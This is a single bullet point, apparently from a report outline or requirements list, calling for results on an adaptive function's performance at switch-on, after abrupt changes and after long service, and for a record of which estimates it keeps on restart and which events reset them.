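- Results for the adaptive function's own task at switch-on, after abrupt changes and after long service, with a record of which estimates it keeps when it restarts and which events reset them.
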